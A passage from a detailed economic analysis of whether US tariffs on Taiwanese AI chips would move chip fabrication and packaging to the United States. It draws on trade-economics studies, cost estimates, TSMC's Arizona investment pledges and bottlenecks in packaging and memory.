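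Moving only the packaging saves about $6,870 under both rules, because the bare die and the memory are worth far less at the border than the finished accelerator. Then also moving die production to Arizona saves another $110 in duty but adds at least $222 in cost. A uniform tariff might therefore bring packaging plants to the United States and leave the fabs in Taiwan. The offset quotas could prevent this if Commerce counts wafer capacity, since a company would then need a fab to earn them.

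Similarly, mounting a Taiwanese accelerator in a server in a third country would probably not give the accelerator a new origin under the reasoning of a 2016 court decision involving Energizer. KPMG (2023) describes that decision, which made it hard for assembly to change a product's origin if its parts already had a predetermined use.

### Building to prevent a tariff

A company may also build a plant to make a future tariff less likely. Grossman and Helpman, in *Foreign Investment with Endogenous Protection*, credit the economist Jagdish Bhagwati with naming this "quid pro quo investment". Unlike a tariff-jumper, which builds a plant to replace its exports, a quid pro quo investor wants to keep exporting and may accept a loss on the plant to do so. If this works, chip imports continue and the new plant may supply only a fraction of the market.

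Bhagwati, Elias Dinopoulos and Kar-yiu Wong described in 1992 how such a plant could win the goodwill of the government that sets the tariffs, or placate the companies, unions and towns that would otherwise lobby for them. But each investor faces a free-rider problem. If TSMC's plant persuades Washington to drop a tariff on Taiwanese chips, every other Taiwanese chipmaker benefits without building anything. In *Quid Pro Quo Foreign Investment* (1989), Dinopoulos modelled companies' responses to the threat of protection under different kinds of competition, and found that they change both their exports and their foreign investment even if the government never acts.

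Taiwan's offset quotas reduce the free-rider problem because each company has to earn its own quota. National Law Review notes that preferential treatment depends on verified US capacity. A 15% ceiling for every Taiwanese company would bring back part of the problem.

#### Evidence from Japanese investment

Blonigen and Feenstra (1997), in *Protectionist Threats and Foreign Direct Investment*, tested these ideas on Japanese investment in 299 US manufacturing industries from 1981 to 1988. They first estimated each industry's probability of winning protection from Japanese imports, using factors such as import growth, union presence and earlier trade cases. They then tested whether a higher probability in one year led to more Japanese investment the next, controlling for protection already in force, exchange rates and other influences.

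Blonigen and Feenstra estimated that a rise in the probability of protection from 5% to 10% increased investment in an average industry by more than 30% in the next period. The threat of protection had about as large an effect as protection already in force.

Companies that invested under the threat of a tariff may have been trying to prevent it, or may only have wanted to be inside the market before it arrived. Blonigen and Feenstra tried to distinguish these motives by the type of investment. A company in a hurry would probably buy an existing American plant, while one seeking goodwill would build a new plant and hire people. They found that the threat substantially increased new plants, expansions and joint ventures, but had little effect on acquisitions.

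They also compared antidumping cases with escape clause cases. In an antidumping case, officials decide whether a foreign company is selling at unfairly low prices and harming American producers, and duties depend on these technical findings. In an escape clause case, the president makes the final decision, so politics matters more. Japanese companies responded more strongly to the threat of escape clause protection, as expected if the companies were trying to influence the decision.

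The evidence that investment lowered the later probability of protection is weaker. The first estimates showed no significant effect. The clearest effect appeared when Blonigen and Feenstra considered only escape clause cases and left out acquisitions. Their data count investments without weighting them by size, because public records gave a dollar value for only half to two-thirds of them, so a 30% rise in the count could consist mostly of small plants.

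The president decides under Section 232, as under the escape clause, which makes quid pro quo investment plausible for chips. But the 30% estimate is a poor guide to chips because it describes an average industry facing a low probability of protection. Only a handful of foreign companies can build a leading-edge fab, and Lutnick has told them to expect a tariff.

### What happened after companies jumped duties

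Most of the evidence on tariffs in force comes from antidumping duties. Blonigen (2000), in *Tariff-Jumping Antidumping Duties*, examined every combination of company and product that US officials investigated between 1980 and 1990. Tariff-jumping was fairly uncommon, and was a realistic option only for multinationals from industrialised countries. Japanese companies did it often, but almost entirely because so many already had experience of running plants abroad. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix have that experience and the money to build. Many of their smaller suppliers do not, and a tariff might just raise the price of their goods.

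Tariff-jumping can also leave the protected companies no better off. Blonigen, Tomlin and Wilson, in *Tariff-jumping FDI and Domestic Firms' Profits*, studied the share prices of American companies that had asked for antidumping duties. A successful case raised their value by about 3% on average, but only if the foreign rival did not build in the United States. New plants and expansions hurt American companies more than acquisitions and joint ventures did. A tariff that brings TSMC to Arizona may therefore be worth little to Intel, which wants to manufacture chips for other companies. The Trump administration also wanted to strengthen Intel's foundry business, and Peng reports that it pressed TSMC to form a partnership with Intel.

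A company already inside the market may gain from a tariff on its foreign rivals. Blonigen and Ohno, in *Endogenous Protection, Foreign Direct Investment and Protection-building Trade*, modelled two foreign companies whose exports influence the tariffs both later face. If one can build a local plant more cheaply than the other, a tariff hurts it less, and it may have a reason to provoke one. A chipmaker with a working US fab could similarly prefer a broad tariff to none, as long as its own imports stayed within its quota.

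Plants built to avoid duties may also not last. Belderbos (2003), in *Antidumping and foreign divestment*, identified 67 production lines that Japanese electronics companies were running in the European Union in 1990 to avoid antidumping duties. Only 31 were still operating in 1999. Electronics companies close many plants as products go out of date, so Belderbos also compared 209 Japanese electronics plants to see whether companies were closing them because the EU was repealing its duties. A fab is harder to abandon than an assembly line because so much of its cost is already spent, but its owner still has to decide every few years whether to buy the machines for the next process node there or in Taiwan.

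### Japanese chipmakers in the 1980s

The closest precedent for the present chip tariff is the dispute over Japanese memory chips. American antidumping cases in 1985 threatened Japanese producers with duties. Peng explains that the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement suspended the DRAM cases, while Japan agreed to monitor export prices and give foreign chipmakers better access to its market. Japanese producers depended heavily on American buyers, so the threat of duties gave Washington strong leverage.

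Japanese companies built chip plants in the US in the 1980s, but the timing only partly matches the tariff threat. NEC opened a fab in Roseville, California, in 1984, before the antidumping cases began. Fujitsu opened one in Gresham, Oregon, in 1988, after the agreement that suspended the duties. Companies still had a reason to build then, because memory chips made in a US plant were not subject to the price monitoring that applied to their exports.

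Fujitsu's case fits the quid pro quo theory best. In 1986 it proposed to merge its chip business with Fairchild Semiconductor, an American company. Blonigen and Feenstra quote an industry analyst who warned at the time that the government might have to respond if Japanese companies began "snapping up weakened U.S. companies". Fujitsu gave up the deal in 1987 after opposition in Washington. The following year it opened its new Oregon fab, which brought jobs.

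Still, the yen rose steeply against the dollar after 1985, which made American land, labour and buildings cheaper for Japanese companies. Blonigen and Feenstra therefore included the exchange rate in their estimates, but two plants are too few for the same adjustment. The 1980s case shows that chipmakers will build in the United States under a trade threat, but not how many of those plants they would have built anyway.

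### The value of waiting

The condition for building assumes that a company must build now or never. In practice, the company can wait to see whether the tariff arrives. Because it cannot recover most of the cost of a fab, waiting may be better even when building now would be profitable.

Suppose that a US plant costs $6 billion more than one in Taiwan, and that a tariff would cost the company $10 billion over the plant's life if it did not build. If the chance of the tariff is 70%, building now is worth 0.7 × $10 billion − $6 billion, or $1 billion on average. If the company waits and builds only once the tariff is certain, it avoids spending the extra $6 billion on a plant it turns out not to need, but it pays the duty during construction. If that duty comes to $1 billion, waiting is worth 0.7 × ($10 billion − $6 billion − $1 billion), or $2.1 billion, and the company should wait. If construction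 takes so long that the duty comes to $3 billion, waiting is worth only $0.7 billion, and the company should build now.

Fabs take years to build, so the threat of a tariff gives chipmakers more reason to act early than it gives companies that can set up an assembly line in months. Postponing the tariff weakens that incentive, because a company that expects a long delay can start building later and still be ready in time.

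Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão have studied how tariff uncertainty affects companies that must spend money before they can export. In a 2015 paper, they found that Portuguese companies exported more once joining the European Community removed the risk of future tariffs there. US tariffs on most Chinese goods were low before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but until then Congress could have raised them sharply. In 2017, Handley and Limão estimated that the reduced threat of higher tariffs explained over a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005.

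These studies concern investment in exporting, so they suggest that the threat of chip tariffs could have an effect even if no company builds in Arizona. A company that might lose access to American buyers has less reason to expand in Taiwan or South Korea. If it does not expand in the United States either, the world has fewer chips than it otherwise would.

The relief is uncertain too. A company that builds a US fab to earn a quota needs Washington to keep both the quota and the tariff for many years, and the president can change a Section 232 duty by proclamation. This gives chipmakers a reason to prefer plants that would make sense without a tariff, either because customers want them or because a subsidy has already paid for part of them.

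## Evidence on whether tariffs move chip plants

The United States has not yet imposed a broad tariff on advanced chips, so nobody can observe how chipmakers respond to one. Economists have instead estimated what a fab would earn in different countries. TSMC's investment pledges provide a rougher test, since some came before the tariff threats and some after.

### Fab 14 in Taiwan or the United States

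Zhuo and Tiew, in *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, calculated what TSMC would have gained or lost by putting one of its Taiwanese fabs in the United States. They combined two industry databases. One records the capacity, technology and owner's spending for every fab in the world each quarter. The other is a survey that records the price, quantity and fab region of 11,927 wafer orders that chip designers placed between late 2003 and 2015. The survey does not name buyers or manufacturers, so Zhuo and Tiew inferred each manufacturer's costs from its published revenue, profit margins and use of capacity.

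In Zhuo and Tiew's model, a chip designer invites bids from every manufacturer with capacity on the right process. The manufacturers undercut one another until one remains, and it charges just under what the runner-up would need to cover its costs. Zhuo and Tiew estimate that a TSMC fab's running cost per wafer is 9.43% lower in Taiwan than in North America, and that making chips in the buyer's own region saves 7.96%.

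Suppose a wafer costs TSMC $3,000 to make in Taiwan and costs its closest rival, also in Asia, $3,200. TSMC wins the order by charging just under $3,200 and earns about $200. If TSMC makes the wafer in the United States, its cost rises by about $280, to about $3,280. If the buyer is American, TSMC saves about $240 by being nearby, so it still wins the order and earns about $160. If the buyer is in Asia, it saves nothing, so the rival wins the order.

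Zhuo and Tiew's data do not include the Arizona fabs, so they chose Fab 14 as their test case because its history resembles TSMC's plan for Arizona. The fab opened in 2004 with TSMC's newest process, 130 nm, and TSMC upgraded it in steps to 40 nm by 2008. A neural network trained on past fab projects predicted that Fab 14 would have cost $7.8 billion to build, expand and upgrade in the United States, about $1.2 billion more than in Taiwan.

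The table gives TSMC's simulated profit from 2004 to 2015, in billions of dollars, before that extra investment. With no added policies, the simulated profit is $74.0 billion, compared with an actual profit of $77.1 billion. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Policies in force | Fab 14 in Taiwan | Fab 14 in the US | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 74.0 | 72.1 | −1.8 |
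| US export controls on China | 67.8 | 66.3 | −1.6 |
| Chinese tax breaks for chipmakers | 70.6 | 68.8 | −1.8 |
| Both | 65.0 | 63.4 | −1.6 |
| Both, plus a US tariff | 65.0 | 70.9 | +5.9 |

Without a tariff, most of the loss from moving comes late in the fab's life. Until about 2010, few manufacturers could match Fab 14's processes and most buyers of advanced chips were American, so TSMC would have recovered nearly all of the higher cost of a US fab by being close to them. TSMC stopped upgrading Fab 14 after 2008. Rivals then learned to make the same chips and a growing share of buyers were outside the United States, so a US fab would have lost orders to cheaper Asian ones.

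Zhuo and Tiew modeled the tariff as a reduction in what American buyers would pay a foreign fab, equal to 10% of the basic cost of making the wafer, or $300 in the example. If TSMC and its rival are both in Asia, both bids rise by $300. TSMC still wins and still earns $200, and the American buyer pays the duty, so the tariff hardly changes TSMC's profit when Fab 14 stays in Taiwan. Buyers had few ways to avoid the tariff, since only 6% of the orders in the data went to North American fabs. But if TSMC's fab is in the United States, only the rival's bid rises, to $3,500. TSMC can charge almost that much and earn about $460. Almost all of the $5.9 billion gain comes in the later years, when foreign rivals can make the same chips and the tariff puts them at a disadvantage.

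#### What the subsidies are worth

Zhuo and Tiew conclude that subsidies like those in the CHIPS Act would roughly cover the extra investment but not the lost profit. They count $0.8 billion for a direct grant and $0.5 billion for the investment tax credit, which at the time repaid 25% of a company's spending on a chip plant. Their figure for the credit looks too low. It matches 25% of the $7.8 billion investment multiplied by a 26% tax rate, which is closer to how one would value a tax deduction. A credit comes off the tax bill itself, so it would be worth the full 25%, or about $1.95 billion.

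Congress has since raised the credit to 35%, which would be worth $2.7 billion. With the grant, the subsidies come to $3.5 billion, more than the $3.0 billion of extra investment and lost profit. The subsidies would really be worth somewhat less, because the credit reduces the deductions a company can claim later and might not cover every upgrade. Still, subsidies alone could bring a US fab close to breaking even, so a new fab in Arizona is not in itself evidence that tariffs work.

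#### How far the result applies to AI chips

The assumed 10% tariff is cautious, given that officials were discussing 25%. But it applies to every order an American buyer places abroad, even for chips that never enter the United States, which no real tariff would do.

In the model, the tariff improves the US location's position by $7.5 billion, from a loss of $1.6 billion to a gain of $5.9 billion. Without subsidies, $2.8 billion of that improvement would cover the extra investment and lost profit from moving the fab. If the improvement shrinks in proportion to the share of sales taxed, the tariff would need to apply to a little over a third of sales for the move to break even, but the January duty applies to very few.

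The model also assumes that only one fab moves. If Samsung and others built fabs in the United States too, they would compete for the same American orders and TSMC would gain less.

The age of the data matters most for AI accelerators. Zhuo and Tiew saw no chip that only one manufacturer could make, whereas TSMC now makes almost every leading AI chip. A sole bidder in their model already charges the most the buyer will pay, so it would have to absorb a duty by cutting its price. That would give TSMC a stronger reason to move than the results suggest. But if TSMC charges less than its customers would pay, it can pass the duty on and stay in Taiwan. Orders from before 2015 can't show which case better describes TSMC.

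Much of the $5.9 billion comes from American buyers, who in the example pay $300 more per wafer wherever TSMC builds, so it is also not a gain for the United States. Zhuo and Tiew warn that buyers would probably lose a great deal, but their model does not measure how much. Their sources run only to July 2025, so they do not consider the offset quotas.

### How much more a US wafer costs

Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in the US range from under 10% to 50%. In TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025), the analyst G. Dan Hutcheson puts the extra cost of processing a wafer in Arizona at just under 10%. American labour is far more expensive, but the fabs are so automated that labour makes up less than 2% of the total cost. Machines account for well over two-thirds, which narrows the gap. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes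 chip tariffs, gives a figure of about 30% for building and running a US fab over ten years in *Trump's Proposed Tariffs on Taiwanese Semiconductors Would Backfire* (2025). The highest figure, 50%, appears in *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies.

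These estimates measure different costs. Zhuo and Tiew's 9.43% covers only running costs, and the US fab they describe also costs about a sixth more to build. ITIF's figure combines running and construction costs. The estimates also come from people with a stake in the result. TechInsights sells the cost model behind its figure, and chip designers use that model to dispute foundries' prices, so its customers have reason to prefer a low estimate. A high estimate helps CCIA argue that US plants cannot soon replace imports.

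The age of the plant probably explains much of the rest. Hutcheson says that 50% extra is a rule of thumb for the first fab at a new site with an untrained workforce. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) estimates a learning rate of around 22%, which by the usual measure means that unit costs fall 22% each time total past output doubles. If Arizona has made a quarter as many wafers as Taiwan on the same process, it is two doublings behind, and Taiwan's unit cost would be about 61% of Arizona's (0.78 × 0.78). The real gap should be smaller, because the paper also finds that much of the learning crosses borders. Arizona's wafers could therefore have cost 50% more than Taiwan's at the start and 10% more later.

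The tariff needed to move a fab depends partly on the size of the cost gap. The 35% credit on a $20 billion fab is worth $7 billion. A fab making 20,000 wafers a month produces 2.4 million over ten years, so the credit comes to about $2,900 a wafer. If each wafer costs $20,000 to make, the credit covers a gap of up to about 15%. That is enough if TechInsights' estimate is right, ignoring any support the company would get in Taiwan. If ITIF's or CCIA's is right, the company also needs something else, such as a higher price, a grant or a tariff.

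The broad tariff that Trump is considering could widen the gap, because it might cover chipmaking machines. ITIF's *Short-Circuited* (2025) cites an industry estimate that each 1% duty on a fab's inputs adds 0.64% to the cost of building it. A 25% duty would add 16%, about as much as the difference in building cost that Zhuo and Tiew found. Taiwan says it has secured exemptions for plant materials, which would reduce the added cost.

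#### Subsidies, learning and the risk of war

An early subsidy has a lasting effect on where chips are made because a plant that starts sooner gains experience and lowers its costs sooner. A tariff could do the same if it lasted long enough. But Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Although a tariff can give a company a reason to build an American plant, the plant's costs fall quickly only if the company also sends its engineers and know-how. Goldberg and colleagues have left simulations of the subsidies to later work, so their estimates do not show how many plants a given subsidy would move.

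Miao (2024), in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, modelled foundries that choose whether to adopt newer processes while trade might be cut off. The best subsidy is low when that risk is low. This is a reason to pay for a plant that would lose money in normal times, as insurance against a blockade or a war over Taiwan. The model is less informative about where a company would build because, as Zhuo and Tiew point out, it lets foundries adjust their capacity freely from one period to the next, whereas a real fab takes years to build and cannot move.

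### What explains TSMC's pledges

In six years, TSMC has raised its planned US investment from $12 billion (Faisal, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*, 2026) to $265 billion (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, 2026).

| Date | Pledge | Total | US policy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First fab | $12 billion | No CHIPS Act and no broad chip tariff |
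| 2022–2024 | Second and third fabs | $65 billion | CHIPS Act, with a 25% tax credit and a $6.6 billion grant to TSMC |
| March 2025 | Another $100 billion | $165 billion | 25% tax credit; Trump threatening chip tariffs |
| July 2026 | Another $100 billion | $265 billion | 35% tax credit; offset quotas promised to Taiwan |

U.S. officials and TSMC now give different totals for the company's U.S. investment. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, announced a further $100 billion at the groundbreaking on December 4. Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026) reports that Trump gave the total as $365 billion and that the company said it was still $265 billion. The White House repeated the higher figure the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground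 on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). Until TSMC changes its own figure, there is no new pledge for tariffs to explain.

The tariff threats of 2025 came too late to explain the first $65 billion, so they could account for at most $200 billion, three-quarters of the total. ITIF notes that 14 Taiwanese suppliers of chemicals, gases and other inputs had already set up in the United States by January 2025.

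TSMC's March 2025 pledge is weak evidence that tariffs move chip plants. TSMC pledged the $100 billion about five weeks after Trump proposed duties on Taiwanese chips in late January. Five weeks is enough time to decide when to announce a plan, but hardly enough to decide to build several fabs. The Diplomat (2025) called Trump's claim of victory hollow, because nobody had announced substantive changes to the arrangement TSMC already had under the CHIPS Act. Peng also thinks Trump overstates what the threats achieved.

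The tariff is a more plausible explanation for the July 2026 pledge. The pledge came six months after the United States promised Taiwanese companies offset quotas, and the Commerce Department credits that deal for the investment. The department has an obvious interest in saying so, but the incentive was in place by then, as it had not been in March 2025. TSMC also already had a site in Arizona. ITIF estimates that a new US fab can take over five years to build and an expansion of an existing site up to three, so TSMC could expect to have new capacity there while a tariff was still in force.

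AI demand was growing over the same period and, with TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines already full, it probably explains most of the increase in the company's construction worldwide. ITIF cites a forecast by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Deloitte that annual sales of chips for AI data centres will grow tenfold between 2025 and 2028, to $1.2 trillion. Meeting that demand requires new fabs, but they need not be in Arizona because accelerators are cheap to ship, so location still depends on customers' wishes, subsidies and tariffs.

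The 35% tax credit is worth up to $35 billion on a $100 billion investment, more than five times TSMC's $6.6 billion CHIPS Act grant. ITIF reported in June that companies had to begin construction before the credit expired at the end of 2026 to claim it. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab on December 4. If that fab costs $20 billion, missing the deadline could have cost the company $7 billion, so the credit explains the date at least as well as the tariff does.

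The tariff threat therefore probably added something to the 2026 pledge, and perhaps to the size or timing of the 2025 one, but the dates do not allow a more exact estimate. The pledges also look partly like quid pro quo investment, since TSMC announced the 2025 one alongside Trump and Lutnick. A large pledge can win goodwill as soon as it is announced, whereas a fab avoids a duty only once it is producing, so actual construction is better evidence of tariff-jumping than the $265 billion figure.

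### Dearer chips and data centres abroad

A tariff that attracts fabs also makes American data centres more expensive. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, projects that they will install over $1.4 trillion of chips by 2030, most of them imported. American Action Forum's *A Semi Semiconductor Tariff* estimates that a flat 25% chip tariff would cost American consumers and businesses nearly $31 billion, but does not account for the lower rates in US trade deals. Two other studies estimate the wider damage.

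ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) assumes that a 25% tariff would raise the price of information and communications technology (ICT) by 22.6%, the increase over existing duties. US chip imports, which were $48.1 billion in 2025, would then fall by 26%, or $12.5 billion. This fall equals 3.2% of the country's stock of ICT equipment, which ITIF estimates at $396 billion. Each 1% fall in the stock lowers GDP by 0.06%, so growth would be 0.19% lower in the first year. By the tenth year the effect would reach 0.60%, for a total loss of $1.6 trillion.

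| Tariff rate | Effect on GDP growth, first year | Effect on GDP growth, tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.06% | −0.17% |
| 25% | −0.19% | −0.60% |
| 50% | −0.40% | −1.94% |

These numbers are not very reliable. ITIF raises the price of every ICT product by the full 22.6%, although Zhuo and Tiew cite figures showing that chips made up only about a quarter of the value of electronic systems. It also bases its $396 billion on equipment in manufacturing alone, which is too small a base for the whole economy and exaggerates the percentage fall. However, ITIF makes its estimate smaller by counting only chips that are imported as chips. The processing units in Hsiao's figures were worth three times as much in just half a year. As a rough check, ITIF's first-year loss of $170 per person comes to $58 billion, more than four times the drop in chip purchases that is supposed to cause it.

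ITIF, which calls itself nonpartisan, wants Washington to remove the chip tariffs, extend the 35% credit to 2030 and widen it to chip design. These changes would help the technology companies that would otherwise pay the tariffs. ITIF expects a tariff to slow the construction of data centres but does not estimate how many would move abroad.

CCIA does attempt this, though only in combination with other effects. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, assumes that 78% of data-centre spending goes on computing equipment, that the United States imports 80% of this, and that a 25% tariff would cover servers as well as chips. Multiplying the three gives a tax of 15.6% on building a data centre. Wagener then estimates how much planned spending companies would cancel, delay beyond 2030 or move abroad:

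- 10% for large cloud companies that pay from their own cash, which account for 60% of planned spending
- 40% for developers that rely on debt, which account for 30%
- 20% for the remaining 10%

The weighted average is 20%, or $450 billion of the $2.25 trillion that Wagener expects companies to spend between 2026 and 2030. He estimates the cost at about $90 billion of GDP a year.

Stan notes that CCIA's members include companies that would pay the tariff. The shares of spending affected, which are Wagener's own judgement, matter more to the $450 billion figure than the 80% import share, which Stan considers the most important assumption. Halving the spending shares would halve the $450 billion, while varying the import share across Wagener's range of 70% to 90% would only change the tax to between 13.7% and 17.6%. Wagener reasons that the tax would wipe out most of the expected return on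 debt-financed projects, which is plausible, but delaying a project to 2031 is a much smaller loss than cancelling it.

The 25% rate may also be too high. If the 15% ceiling that Taiwan says it has secured covered servers, the tax would be 9.4%. Wagener estimates that exempting servers altogether would reduce the tax to about 4.7%, even at the full rate.

Wagener names Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf as places that would become more attractive for data centres. American companies would still own many of the data centres there, but they would be under another government's jurisdiction, and US officials would need its cooperation to inspect them. A tariff could therefore give Washington more authority over the plants that make AI chips but less over the data centres that use them.

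The January duty's exemption for data centres avoids this problem, but it also removes most of the reason to move a fab. Offset quotas could protect data centres and still reward new fabs if server importers could use them. Extending the tax credit, as ITIF recommends, would attract fabs without raising the price of chips, but it could cost taxpayers up to $35 billion for every $100 billion that chipmakers invest.

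## Which parts of chip production have moved

By December 2026 TSMC was making AI processors in Arizona and sending them to Taiwan for packaging. It had one fab running in Arizona, another ready for machines to be installed and three more at earlier stages. Most other parts of the supply chain had moved less. TSMC's $265 billion pledge covers all these fabs and several that have only been announced, so it is a poor guide to what the United States can make today.

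### Wafer fabrication

TSMC's first Arizona fab reached volume production on its 4 nm process in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* (Pollard and Brown, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, puts the fab's output at up to 24,000 wafers a month, or 2.3% of the world's advanced wafers in 2026. That implies a world total of about 1.04 million a month, so "advanced" here probably includes nodes as old as 7 nm.

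The fab could supply more than 2.3% of the dies used for AI, because the largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced logic dies in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the two figures use similar definitions and the fab made only AI processors, it could supply about a fifth of the dies those designers used (2.3 ÷ 12). The real share is lower, because TSMC also makes chips for other customers in Arizona and demand for AI chips has grown since.

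The table shows how far each TSMC plant in Arizona had got.

| Plant | Process | Latest status | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm | Under construction, machines due in September 2027 | No official date |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm or newer | Site preparation (July 2026) | No date |
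| Fifth fab | Not specified | Broke ground on December 4, 2026 | No date |
| Sixth fab | Not specified | Planned | No date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Under construction | By 2029 |
| Second packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Planned | No date |
| Four or more further plants | 2 nm and below, plus packaging | Pledged in July 2026 | No firm schedule |

Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, expected machines to start arriving at the second fab in the fourth quarter of 2026, about three quarters before production. At the same pace, the third fab would start in mid-2028. TSMC originally promised 2 nm chips from the third fab before the end of the decade. In October 2025 it said it would bring that date forward, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*, but it has not announced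 a new date.

Accounts differ on what the July pledge will pay for. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists four more fabs, for a total of ten, plus two packaging plants. The U.S. Department of Commerce also counts 12 facilities. But on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the money would probably build "four or more" plants and confirmed that he was counting fabs and packaging plants together, so the total could be fewer than ten fabs. TSMC's website describes only six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre as under way, and calls the rest an intention. Wei told investors that the timing would depend on the market and on customers.

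TSMC is also expanding at home. In October, Wei said that it was building nearly 20 plants (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Over the next few years it will build 13 in Taiwan, for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging, and five or six abroad. Wei also said that TSMC was considering sites in Texas and discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant, but it has not committed to either.

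TSMC is unlikely to finish its $265 billion Arizona programme by 2030. The company plans to spend between $60 billion and $64 billion worldwide in 2026. If a third of that, about $20 billion, went to Arizona every year, the programme would take about 13 years. It should take less time than that because TSMC expects its budget to grow.

Intel already makes more advanced chips in Arizona than TSMC does. In late 2025 it began volume production on 18A, its rival to TSMC's 2 nm process, at a fab in Chandler. It has used the process mainly for its own processors. In early 2025 Intel postponed the first of its planned Ohio fabs to 2030 or 2031.

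Samsung has made older chips in Austin, Texas, for decades. It planned to start 2 nm production in nearby Taylor in 2026, and Tesla agreed in 2025 to buy $16.5 billion of chips from it. The Taylor fab would add to US capacity for leading-edge logic, but designers of AI chips can't switch from TSMC quickly. Wei estimates that it takes about five years to learn a new foundry's process, test designs and build up production.

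### Taiwan's lead and its technology export rule

TSMC began large-scale 2 nm production in Taiwan in the fourth quarter of 2025, when its Arizona fab was making 4 nm chips. It started 3 nm production in Taiwan in late 2022, and its second Arizona fab will follow nearly five years later. If the third Arizona fab starts making 2 nm chips in mid-2028, the delay for that process will be under three years. By then TSMC expects to be starting volume production of A14, its 1.4 nm process, in Taiwan. It says A14 will run 10–15% faster than 2 nm at the same power, or use 25–30% less power at the same speed.

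This gap matters less for AI accelerators than for phones, because Nvidia does not use TSMC's newest process. Its Blackwell processors use a 4 nm process, which TSMC can already run in Arizona. The next generation, Rubin, uses 3 nm.

The Taiwanese government also limits which processes TSMC can take abroad. In 2025 Taiwan's legislature strengthened the government's power to refuse overseas investments that threaten national security. Officials had followed a principle called N-1, which kept foreign plants at least one generation behind a company's newest process in Taiwan. In November 2025 they described a stricter rule, N-2, which requires a two-generation gap.

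The effect of N-2 depends on how officials count generations. TSMC describes A14 as a full generation after 2 nm. If only full generations count, TSMC can't make 3 nm chips in Arizona until A14 enters production in Taiwan in 2028. But TSMC plans to start 3 nm production in Arizona in 2027, so officials must be using a looser count. They might treat A16, an improved version of 2 nm, as its own generation, or count back from the newest process in development.

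If A16 counts as a generation, 2 nm production could move to Arizona once A14 production starts in Taiwan, which fits a 2028 start for the third fab. If it doesn't, 2 nm would have to wait for A14's successor, probably until 2030 or later. Taiwan's interpretation of the rule could therefore delay Arizona's 2 nm production by years, even if TSMC finishes the fab on time.

### Where an Arizona die goes next

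In July 2026 TSMC made some of the first processors for Nvidia's GB300 servers in Arizona. The processors still had to be sent to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, according to *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem 2026), which cites Taiwan's *Commercial Times*. No US plant that could take over this work is due to open before 2028, so processors made in Arizona almost certainly still need to be packaged in Taiwan in December.

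A processor that TSMC makes in Phoenix for an American data centre therefore crosses the Pacific twice. TSMC ships it to Taiwan, where it is joined to memory that usually comes from South Korea. The finished accelerator can then return to the United States for assembly into a server. Foxconn (Hon Hai) has a GB300 server plant in Houston, and Wistron has an assembly line in Dallas.

The first US alternative may come from Amkor, an American packaging company. Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026) reports that TSMC signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to buy advanced packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona. Amkor is still building its Arizona campus. When it broke ground in 2025, it expected to start production in early 2028. TSMC's own packaging plant should open by 2029, according to Pollard and Brown.

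Until then, more wafers from Arizona will not necessarily mean more accelerators, because dies made there share the same packaging lines as dies made in Taiwan. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth.

Intel could provide some relief, since it already has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico. Wei welcomed EMIB-T, an Intel method that competes with CoWoS, because it would let customers package more of TSMC's dies. But a customer would have to redesign a CoWoS accelerator to use EMIB-T.

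Packaging is cheaper to relocate than fabrication. TSMC will spend 70–80% of its 2026 budget on advanced processes and 10–20% ($6–13 billion) on packaging, testing, mask-making and other items combined. The delay in Arizona is therefore probably due more to when TSMC started building than to the cost.

Making AI chips in the United States from start to finish would require making their memory there, a step Saleem omits in writing that TSMC need only add CoWoS packaging.

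### High-bandwidth memory

The United States makes almost no HBM. SK Hynix and Samsung, the two largest suppliers, make the memory dies for their HBM in South Korea. Micron is American, but it has relied on plants in Japan and Taiwan for its HBM.

In 2024, SK Hynix announced a $3.87 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, with production due in the second half of 2028. The plant will package high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacking the memory dies and testing the finished stacks. The dies will still come from South Korea, so the plant will bring only the last stage of HBM production to the United States.

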